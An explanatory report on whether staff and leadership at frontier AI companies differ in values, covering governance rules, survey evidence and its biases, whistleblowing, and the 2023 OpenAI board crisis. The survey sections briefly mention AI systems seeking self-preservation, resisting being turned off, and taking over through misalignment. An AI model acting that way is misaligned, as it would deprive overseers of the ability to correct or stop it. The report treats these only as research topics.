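# Differences between staff and leadership values inside frontier AI companies

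## What a gap between staff and leadership is, and how it can be observed

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which develops its models at Google DeepMind; and Meta. Many people who work at these companies, including some chief executives, have warned publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe. The companies have also made safety commitments, which are public promises to do or not do certain things, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Keeping these commitments takes time and money, so eventually someone inside the company wants to loosen one and someone else objects.

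Disputes between staff and leadership sometimes set cautious researchers against commercial executives, as outsiders often imagine. But staff have also defended a commercially minded chief executive against a board, and have signed the same warnings as their bosses. So it is an open question whether the two groups want different things and, if they do, whether the difference affects any decisions.

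Staff are the employees who do not set company policy, from engineers to team leads. Safety staff are the staff who work on making models safe. Leadership is the chief executive, other top executives and founders with executive power. The board of directors belongs to neither group.

### Who decides

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate safeguards for three stages that a new model passes through: research, when the company keeps the model in an isolated computing environment; internal use, when employees work with it under close monitoring; and release. At each stage, someone has to decide whether to continue. Someone also has to decide how much computing power and staff time to give safety work, which affects the other decisions because a test can't delay a release if nobody had time to run it.

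OpenAI has set out its division of powers in unusual detail. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and recommends a response. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision, accepts any remaining risk and provides the resources for safeguards. The leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, written to meet Californian and European law, still referred readers to these rules. The rules may change, however, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its model Astra neared a critical threshold for cyber capability. New monitoring carried a computing overhead of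 about 20%, which gives some idea of the resources at stake in an argument over safety spending.

Training decisions have had less formal structure than release decisions, though this is changing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards.

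At Anthropic, two people hold the equivalent power. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy is a public framework that ties development and release to safety measures. Version 3.4, from July 2026, leaves the final judgment on a risk assessment, and on the development or release plans that follow from it, to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The board normally learns of the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic designed to have no financial interest in the company and to choose a majority of its board. But the board and the Trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that rivals' models already pose. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also allowed the Trust to request outside reviews of its risk reports (Anthropic, 2026).

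Google's arrangements are harder to see from outside. Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum within Google DeepMind that approves model releases, alongside a council of senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the rules the laboratory published in April 2026, criticises the rules for their thin governance section and their reliance on internal judgment.

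A board can usually dismiss the chief executive, which is a crude measure, and in some companies it can also overrule particular decisions. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can review the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, says the committee in effect has a right of approval, including the power to halt a release. A board that depends on the leadership for its information may struggle to use such a right in time. Directors also have to consider more than safety. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must balance its shareholders' interests against its stated mission of developing AI responsibly.

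Safety teams mostly sit inside the research organisation, under managers who answer to the chief executive. Even basic facts about these teams can be disputed. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denied it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, both sides agreed that senior staff in existing teams now handled areas such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI added that the leaders of this work all reported to its head of safety. They disagreed about whether this amounted to disbanding the team. The answer matters for staff influence because three specialists in different places may find it harder to object to a release than a single team with its own head.

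Safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have formal ways to advise leadership but no formal veto, with the partial exception of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. To hold a reluctant leadership to a commitment, they need some other source of influence.

### Values, beliefs and positions

Suppose that a company plans to release a model on 1 March. A safety researcher wants six more weeks to test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The chief executive wants to keep the date. Waiting would cost $200 million in lost sales. On a simple expected-cost calculation the delay is worthwhile if

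p × H > C

where p is the amount by which the extra testing lowers the probability of a serious incident, H is the harm of such an incident expressed in money, and C is the cost of waiting.

The researcher and the executive may differ in their values, meaning that they want different outcomes or weigh safety, money and speed differently. For example, both may accept that testing would lower the probability of harm by 1 in 1,000. The researcher values the harm at $500 billion, and so concludes that the delay is worth $500 million and the company should wait. The executive gives less weight to harm that falls on strangers and values it at $50 billion, and so concludes that the delay is worth only $50 million and does not justify losing $200 million.

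Or they may want the same thing but have different beliefs about the facts. Both now put the harm at $500 billion, but the executive thinks the testing would lower the probability by only 1 in 10,000, because earlier tests found nothing alarming. The delay is again worth $50 million to the executive and $500 million to the researcher.

In a difference of position, the executive and the researcher agree on every number but choose differently because their jobs differ. The executive has told investors to expect the product in March and will have to explain the missing revenue to the board if it is delayed. The researcher's job is to find hazards, and nobody will reproach them for a lost sale. If the two swapped jobs, each would probably make the other's argument.

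Differences of belief, position and values would look much the same to an observer, perhaps even in the wording of the emails, but they have different remedies. Better evidence can settle a difference of belief. Changing the incentives may remove a difference of position, for instance through a law that makes competitors wait as well. A difference of values can remain after both, and then the outcome depends on bargaining or on who has the power to decide.

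Real disputes mix the three. An executive whose company needs revenue has a motive to believe the lower estimate of risk, and people who choose safety jobs were probably more worried than average before they arrived. Beliefs about competitors are especially easy to mistake for values. A leader who expects a less careful rival to release a similar model anyway will think that waiting does little for safety, even if that leader greatly fears a catastrophe. Differences of position can produce conflict even when nobody has bad motives. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that its safety goals can require sacrifices from several parts of the company and be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

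### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of what people do when an organisation they belong to disappoints them. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change the organisation by complaining, arguing or organising, which he called voice. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and so gives them more time to try to change it.

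The possibility of exit strengthens voice, since managers listen more carefully to someone they might lose. Actual exit weakens voice, and Hirschman worried that the first to leave tend to be those who care most about quality and would have complained most effectively.

AI researchers are an extreme case because they are scarce and well paid, and a rival will often hire them quickly. Their threats to leave should therefore carry weight, especially when many make them together, because a company that loses a whole team loses months of work and may lose its knowledge to a competitor. But easy exit also tempts people to leave without first arguing for change. Employees who would forfeit shares by leaving early, however, have a financial reason to stay.

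Staff who are equally hard to replace do not all have the same leverage either. Engineers whose work the next model depends on can delay it by leaving. Safety researchers may be just as hard to replace, but if their work mainly slows releases down, leaders under commercial pressure might not miss them immediately. Their departure still hurts the company's reputation, recruitment and standing with regulators.

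Hirschman also pointed out that leaving an organisation does not always protect people from the harm it does. An official who resigns over a disastrous war still lives in the country that is fighting it. Similarly, resigning from an AI company does not protect anyone from an AI catastrophe, so someone who fears one has a reason to stay and argue, possibly for a very long time and with little effect. Hirschman discussed how governments can tame internal critics by giving them a recognised role as dissenters, whose objections everyone expects and discounts. A safety team could end up in that role. It could also be preventing worse decisions that outsiders never hear about, and the fact that its members have stayed does not show which is happening.

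### What each kind of evidence leaves out

Outsiders cannot observe the full range of opinion within these companies. The available evidence comes from people who chose to act, or from documents that somebody had a reason to release. Selection effects distort this evidence, because people who speak, sign or leave differ from those who do not.

Resignations are the most visible evidence of a gap between staff and leadership, but they leave out the employees who stayed, whether because they agreed with the leadership, needed the money or hoped to do more good inside. People who leave and publicly give safety as the reason are likely to be more worried than their former colleagues, so their statements tend to exaggerate the gap. Resignations can also make the gap look smaller, because if the most critical employees leave, the remaining staff will look closer to the leadership even though nobody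 has changed their mind. Silence from former employees is ambiguous, since they may have signed a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the company. Anthropic has committed not to use such clauses to prevent anyone from raising safety concerns. Where a company has made and kept such a promise, the silence of former staff is somewhat better evidence that they had no serious complaint.

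An open letter shows how many people signed it, but rarely how many read it and declined. Some employees who agree with the letter don't sign because they fear for their jobs, which makes support look too small. Support can also look too large, because if colleagues can see who has signed, some people will sign to avoid standing out. Drafters also choose wording that many people can accept, so those who sign the same letter may still disagree about what should follow from it.

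The public record of whistleblowing, the reporting of suspected danger or wrongdoing, omits concerns that a company resolved internally and those that employees never reported. It therefore understates the number of concerns and probably overstates the share that were handled badly. Employees also can only report what they know. Since July 2026 Anthropic has promised its fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees. It had previously promised them to all staff with regular clearance, who now receive a minimally redacted version. The company cited the sensitivity of some information and its own growth. Official channels also tend to be limited to rule violations, which leaves an employee who thinks a rule is too weak with nothing to report.

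Pay arrangements show people's financial incentives, but not how the same people would have behaved with less money at stake. An employee with valuable shares who supports a fast release may have supported it anyway. Unless researchers can compare people with different holdings, they will usually overestimate the influence of money from this evidence.

Surveys can reach staff who have neither resigned nor signed anything, but it is hard to know whether they understate or overstate discontent overall. Staff may refuse to answer or doubt that their answers are anonymous, which would hide discontent, while people with strong views on AI risk may be keener to reply, which would inflate it. Surveys also usually leave out leadership's side of the comparison, because there are too few top executives to measure their opinions well.

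Leaks over-represent conflict, because people rarely leak records of meetings where everyone agreed. The leaker also chooses which document to release and when, and may be an executive in a power struggle rather than a worried engineer. Court documents are better in one respect, since they include sworn testimony and private messages that the writers never expected to become public. They are among the few sources on what leaders told each other in private. But only some disputes reach a court, lawyers select the passages that help their side, and the documents focus on conflict between founders and barely mention ordinary staff.

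Leaders' public statements need the same caution. Executives speak to investors, regulators, customers and possible recruits at once, and the law sometimes restricts what they can say. Anthropic announced its plan for a stock market listing under Rule 135 of the US Securities Act, which lets a company give notice of an offering so long as the notice contains little beyond basic facts. The flat tone of such a notice is therefore not evidence of indifference to safety. Nor is a chief executive's warning about catastrophe proof of private conviction, since warnings can also attract recruits and influence regulators. Comparing what staff say in confidence with what leaders say in public will tend to show a gap even where the two groups agree.

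OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, sets out terms for outside evaluators with continuing access inside the company, including discussions with employees. These evaluators could hear from some of the staff whom other sources miss because they neither leave nor speak publicly, though the evaluators work within a scope agreed with the company.

### Six questions for every dispute

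Given evidence this patchy, a single dispute proves little. Comparing several is more informative, provided that one asks the same things about each.

1. What had the company promised? A precise public commitment makes it possible to tell whether the leadership broke it. With a vague one, staff and leaders may sincerely disagree about what it required.

2. What pressed against the promise? A competitor's release, a shortage of computing power, a government contract and a planned share sale are different pressures, and they fall on different people.

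3. What did staff do? They may have argued internally, signed a letter, gone to a regulator or resigned. It also matters how many acted and whether others organised on the opposite side.

4. What leverage did they have? This means asking what the leadership stood to lose by ignoring them, and whether a board, a court, a law or a rival employer made the threat more credible.

5. What changed afterwards? A new policy or an apology is easier to observe than a change in conduct, so the better test is whether the company later spent the money, delayed the model or gave up the contract.

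6. What else could explain the outcome? A company may retreat because staff objected, but also because a customer left, a regulator intervened or the original plan stopped making commercial sense. The same applies to motives. Before attributing a quarrel to different values, one has to ask whether different estimates of the risk, or simply different jobs, would have produced it too.

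## What surveys of AI researchers and company staff show

No public poll appears to have asked staff and leadership at a frontier AI company the same questions, which would be the most direct way to find out whether they want different things. Researchers have run large surveys of the AI field, but most people in the field work outside these companies. There are also a few small studies of company staff. Leaders' views are available only from their own public statements.

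The nearest equivalent is a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at ordinary businesses, described in HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*. Three in ten employees thought it unsafe to tell their employer about harmful or unethical conduct by an AI system, for fear of retaliation, while 90% of executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI. The two groups were answering different questions, so their views may be closer than these figures suggest. If most of the other seven in ten employees do feel safe, an executive who thinks employees are generally comfortable is roughly right.

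### What AI researchers in general believe

The research organisation AI Impacts has run the largest surveys. For its third, released in January 2024, it invited about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered. It asked them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Half gave 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that the typical answer in the 2022 survey was also 5%, and 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI.

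Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the third survey after reading the questions. He objected that many of them reflected the viewpoint of people who already fear an AI catastrophe. Some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher expects. A researcher who sees a 50% chance of such a machine, and a 10% chance of disaster if it is built, would answer 10% under that assumption but put the overall risk from it at 5%. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen.

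Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that at least one survey should establish whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. That seems reasonable, but a probability given on request does not show how much someone worries about the risk. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey with an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" About 3% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk, and the share was similar in universities and industry. Far more people worried about how others would use AI once it left the laboratory. Both results can be right, since someone may put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misuse. But a pollster's choice of question could make the same workforce look alarmed or relaxed.

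Neither survey separates safety researchers from other engineers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, does. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship on AI risk. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with these average scores:

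| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

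On the first two statements, safety researchers' answers differ widely from everyone else's, while those of academics and industry staff are similar. Industry staff were the most inclined to call the risks overstated but the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time. The groups are tiny, though. The averages are consistent with 7 safety researchers and 14 people from industry, so changing one safety researcher's answer by one point would shift that group's average by 0.14. The gaps of about two points are probably real, but the differences between academics and industry staff could easily be noise. The industry group also includes engineers and researchers at any kind of company.

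If frontier AI companies resemble this sample, their safety staff may disagree more with their engineering colleagues than those engineers do with the chief executive, so it would be misleading to treat staff as one side of a dispute.

Field attributes the divide mostly to differences in belief. Only 21% of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation. People who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and causation could run the other way, since people who already worry have more reason to read about safety. When Field gave respondents a short passage on AI risk to read, their opinions hardly changed.

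Safety specialists also disagree with each other. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 of them, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned AI system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. The interviewer found more opposition to the standard views than expected, but had chosen people partly for their diversity of opinion.

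### Studies of company staff

In March 2024 Gladstone AI published a report on AI and national security that the US State Department had commissioned. Gladstone had spoken to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that one employee said their lab had a lax approach to safety because it did not want to slow down. Another feared that their lab could not contain the human-level AI it expected to build soon. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said that staff also worried about how management's incentives affected key decisions. That concern is about the position managers are in, so it would apply even if they shared their staff's fears.

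The complaints were published without a count of how many employees shared them. Harris described his team as "a de-facto clearing house" for the concerns of researchers who doubted their own organisations, and contented employees would have had little reason to contact it. The interviews are good evidence that such worries existed in 2024, but they do not reliably show how common the worries were.

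Later interviews give a more favourable picture of leadership. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited, held in August and September 2025. Seven of those interviewed worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before. The interviews covered the automation of AI research, in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems. Twenty of the 25 named this as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Everyone at a frontier company reported regular internal discussion of it. One said that leaders raised the worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them, and another said that the discussions were "encouraged by the top". The clearest divide was between company researchers and university researchers, who were more sceptical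 of explosive progress.

These interviews count against the idea that worried staff work for complacent bosses. They do not contradict the Gladstone interviews, since a leader can talk openly about a danger and still feel pressure from investors to move quickly. However, seven people are too few to represent thousands, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. Some participants said that strong believers in the technology tend to leave universities for frontier companies, so staff and leaders may agree partly because of who takes these jobs.

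By November 2026 the reported mood was darker. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. The article establishes that this fear exists at both companies, but not what share of staff feel it, because reporters look for people with something to say. It also doesn't show whether leaders share the fear. The July 2026 letter on slowing automated AI development included far more staff than any of these interviews, with more than 1,300 signatures from company employees, but it was a petition, so its signers weren't a representative sample.

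The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people with concerns about their AI employers, has surveyed staff about what happens when they want to object. It sent a separate link for each company through its own network and also made a public call for responses. Its founder, Karl Koch, described early results in 2025 in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*:

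- 55% worked at a company that says it has an internal whistleblowing policy, but did not know that it existed or where to find it.
- Roughly half had little confidence in their own ability to judge whether a risk was serious.
- All were "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand a report or act on it.
- More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.

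Koch gave these percentages without the number of respondents. Eleven people would be enough to produce all of them (6 of 11 is 55%, and 10 of 11 is 91%), though the real number may be much higher. AIWI also campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and people in its network have probably thought about the subject more than their colleagues. As a result, ignorance of internal policies may be even more common among staff whom AIWI did not reach, while distrust of official channels may be less common. Every insider AIWI had spoken to supported publishing the policies, according to *Call on AI Companies*, the post that launched the campaign, and this unanimity is also a reason for some suspicion.

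These figures don't show how many staff had a concern, or how many disagreed with their leaders, but they do suggest that disagreement could easily go unheard. AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes one employee who found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures, and another who expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using them. AI workers more broadly give similar accounts. University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes interviews with engineers who said that raising concerns harmed them professionally, and Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports on a study in which workers kept quiet to protect their reputations. Leaders who hear no objections may sincerely conclude that their staff agree with them.

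AIWI has since opened a second survey, developed with Coventry University, to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. A five-minute core section and an optional ten-minute extension cover what concerns staff might raise, what stops them, how they evaluate a concern and which channels they would use. Every question is optional, even the one about the respondent's employer, which makes it hard to keep impostors out. AIWI therefore plans to ask trivial questions that only insiders could answer and to look for suspicious patterns of completion. On the survey page, the organisers promise "no metadata collection" but also say that they monitor metadata on how people complete the form, an inconsistency that might deter anxious employees from taking part.

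AIWI has promised a report on its survey but does not appear to have published any results yet. The results should give a better picture of how staff raise concerns, but they probably won't show whether executives and staff have different priorities, because the survey is not about that.

### What a low response rate can hide

Low response rates can skew the results of even a perfectly worded survey. About 10% of those invited responded to Field's survey, and about 14% responded to the third AI Impacts survey. Staff at secretive companies may be no more willing to answer.

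Suppose that a company has 1,000 staff and all of them receive a survey. One hundred answer, and 60 of those say that they are worried about safety. The headline will be that 60% of staff are worried, but nobody has learned anything about the other 900. If none of them is worried, the true share is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. If all of them are worried, it is 960 out of 1,000, or 96%. In general, if a fraction r of staff respond and a fraction p of the respondents are worried, the true share lies between

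r × p  and  r × p + (1 − r)

The usual margin of error, about 10 percentage points either way for 100 answers, does not include this uncertainty because it is calculated as if the people who answered were a random sample of the staff.

The extremes are unlikely, but ordinary differences in willingness to answer have large effects. Suppose 60% of respondents say they are worried. If worried staff were twice as likely to respond as their colleagues, perhaps because they care more about the subject, the true share would be about 43%. If they were half as likely, perhaps because they feared exposure, it would be 75%. A 60% result would guarantee that most staff are worried only if more than five in six responded.

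People also have different reasons for not responding. Dietterich declined the AI Impacts survey because he disliked its assumptions, so the results lack a critic of its framing. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally does not answer emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that this tendency skews the sample toward junior people. At a frontier company, such a sample would understate concern if, as one team lead at Anthropic has claimed, concern rises with seniority.

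A smaller survey could be far more informative than a mass email that gets 100 answers. Suppose the company picked 100 staff at random and followed up until 80 had answered. If 60% of the 80 were worried, between 48% and 68% of the full 100 would be worried, depending on the other 20. An estimate for all staff would still have some sampling error.

### Why leaders' estimates cannot be compared directly

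A few leaders have given numbers for the risk from AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said in March 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the risk below 1% in 2023, according to Field. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has declined to give a figure but calls the risk "non-zero". He and Amodei, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI, signed a 2023 statement that called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority but gave no probability.

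Amodei's 25% is not directly comparable with the researchers' 5% or with an estimate from his own safety staff, so it doesn't show that he is more worried than they are. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, Nolan reports. That is a much narrower event than things going badly at some unspecified time, which is what Amodei's figure covers.

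People who agree about AI risk can appear to disagree if they answer different questions. For example, an executive and a researcher might both see a 20% chance that AI eventually goes very badly, including a 10% chance that it causes extinction and a 5% chance that it does so within ten years. If the executive is asked about AI going very badly and the researcher is asked about extinction within ten years, their answers will differ by 15 percentage points.

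The AI Impacts result is the median answer from a large group of published researchers, many of whom have never worked at a frontier company, while a chief executive's figure is one person's opinion. According to Field, about 40% of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, so many researchers gave estimates in the same range as Musk's. The survey answers are nearly three years old or older, and the leaders made their statements at various times since 2023, to audiences that included investors and regulators.

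Even with better-matched questions, the surveys would show only a difference in beliefs, not in values. Field came closer to measuring values by asking when the world should build AI that surpasses the best human scientists. Answers ranged from never to as fast as possible, but they also depended heavily on how dangerous people thought the technology was.

To separate differences in values from differences in beliefs about risk, a poll would have to fix the facts in the question. It could give staff and executives the same figures for the benefit of a delay and ask how much lost revenue the company should accept. If their answers still differed, beliefs about the risk would be a less likely explanation. However, the executives' answers might reflect their accountability to the board rather than their own values.

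## OpenAI, November 2023: staff side with Sam Altman against the board

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Three days later, about 97% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the directors bring him back and resign. No survey of a frontier AI company has come close to that response rate. The evidence that has come out since only weakly supports the idea that the staff cared less about safety than the directors, whose job was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit.

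### Why the board could dismiss a chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company that could raise money from investors and give employees share-like stakes, with the nonprofit's board still in control. According to OpenAI (2019), all investors and employees signed an agreement putting the company's Charter, a statement of its principles, ahead of their financial stakes, and the paperwork opened with a prominent warning to that effect. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

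Shareholders elect the directors of an ordinary company, but a nonprofit has no owners, as David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among the board's most important duties, and that the board may dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Delaware courts judge nonprofit directors by standards developed for ordinary companies, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* explains that the directors nonetheless owe their duties to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could enforce those duties. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, had no vote.

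Altman had presented this arrangement as a safeguard. In May 2023 he told Congress that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". The open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025) later quoted this testimony against him. The following month he said, "The board can fire me, I think that’s important" (Guest and Meaker, 2023, *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*). The promise at stake in November was therefore about who had the final say, not about any particular model or test.

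### The five days

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the president) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three independents, who needed his vote for a majority, dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman.

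The board said it removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board in doing its job (OpenAI, 2023). It gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman quit.

Altman spent the weekend negotiating with the directors, without success. On Sunday they replaced Murati, who wanted him back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Before the stock market opened on Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI unit, and it was willing to hire the rest of OpenAI's staff too.

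The staff letter began circulating the same day. Its signers said they "may choose to resign" and follow Altman to Microsoft. They called on the board to reinstate him and Brockman, appoint new independent directors, and resign. About 500 people had signed at the outset, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. By 5:10 pm Eastern time the count was 738, out of a staff of about 770, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. It reached 747 by the end of the day, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted that the Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

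On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and the technology executive Bret Taylor joined as chair, along with the economist Larry Summers. Altman and Taylor announced in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Altman told the staff that the company had not lost a single employee.

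The board kept its legal power throughout, but that power was of little use when the company might have no employees by the end of the week. In Hirschman's terms, the staff's voice had force because they threatened exit. Microsoft's offer made the threat unusually credible, because employees could leave together and still work for Altman. "It turns out that they couldn’t fire him, and that was bad," the philosopher Toby Ord told Guest and Meaker.

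### Why almost everyone signed

Some employees acted out of loyalty. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that everyone at OpenAI was united and that this was "not a civil war". Murati later testified that employees had pushed for Altman's return on their own, according to *Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman misled her on safety review*. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them of an "evil coup". Her evidence is second-hand, and both accounts could be true, because employees who received calls could also have been sincerely loyal. It is harder to tell whom they were loyal to. The slogan that several staff members posted that Monday, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", was about colleagues and did not mention Altman.

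The board's silence about its reasons also turned people against it. Murati and other executives told the directors that the executive team would quit unless the board explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that even Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing. The letter was largely a complaint about process and competence. But ignorance of the board's reasons cannot explain every signature, because Sutskever and Murati both signed despite knowing more about the case against Altman than almost anyone.

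Staff who signed the letter threatening to leave said they did so because they feared the company would collapse. Sutskever said he was trying to keep OpenAI from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). This is the best-supported explanation, because it comes from sworn testimony by people who had reason to want Altman gone. It is also partly circular, since the main threat to the company was the staff's own promise to leave.

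That circularity can make support look nearly unanimous when it is much weaker. Nobody knows the real proportions at OpenAI, but suppose that half the staff want Altman back and will sign whatever their colleagues do, 45% would rather not sign but will once 40% of their colleagues have, and 5% will never sign. The first group's signatures are enough to bring in the second, so 95% of the staff sign, although only half cared strongly about Altman.

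Social pressure also makes the later signatures weaker evidence of conviction than the earlier ones. Some employees who hesitated received pleading calls and messages from colleagues, and by Monday evening only about 30 people had not signed, which made them conspicuous. But the first 500 signers alone were about 65% of the staff. Signing also required little of employees, because the letter said only that they "may choose to resign", and in the end nobody had to leave.

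Employees with shares to sell also had a financial reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of him. OpenAI was about to complete a tender offer, an arranged sale in which employees of a private company can sell shares to investors. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading the purchase, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and many employees stood to collect millions of dollars. Within hours of Altman's dismissal, Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if he returned.

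The share sale gave employees a large incentive to sign, and the timing fits, but there is little direct evidence of how many signed because of it. If the sale were the main motive, employees with a lot to sell should have signed more readily than recent hires with nothing to sell. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, and only 23 or so people declined to sign. OpenAI had grown from about 100 employees in 2019 to 770, so it almost certainly had more than 23 recent hires without shares to sell, and some of them must have signed. They may have hoped that their equity would be valuable one day. Sutskever testified that he had not been concerned about losing his equity, though his lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth.

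Fear that OpenAI would collapse, made worse by the board's silence, probably led the most people to sign the letter. The tender offer gave many of them another reason to sign, and nothing published so far can separate the effects of the two motives.

### What the directors knew

The fullest account of the case against Altman is Sutskever's sworn testimony of October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email. He believed that Altman would make the discussions "disappear" if he learned of them.

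Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Isaac (2024) had already reported that she took concerns about Altman's leadership to the board in the weeks before the dismissal. She testified that he told different people opposite things and undermined her. But she also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She evidently did not think her complaints justified dismissing him.

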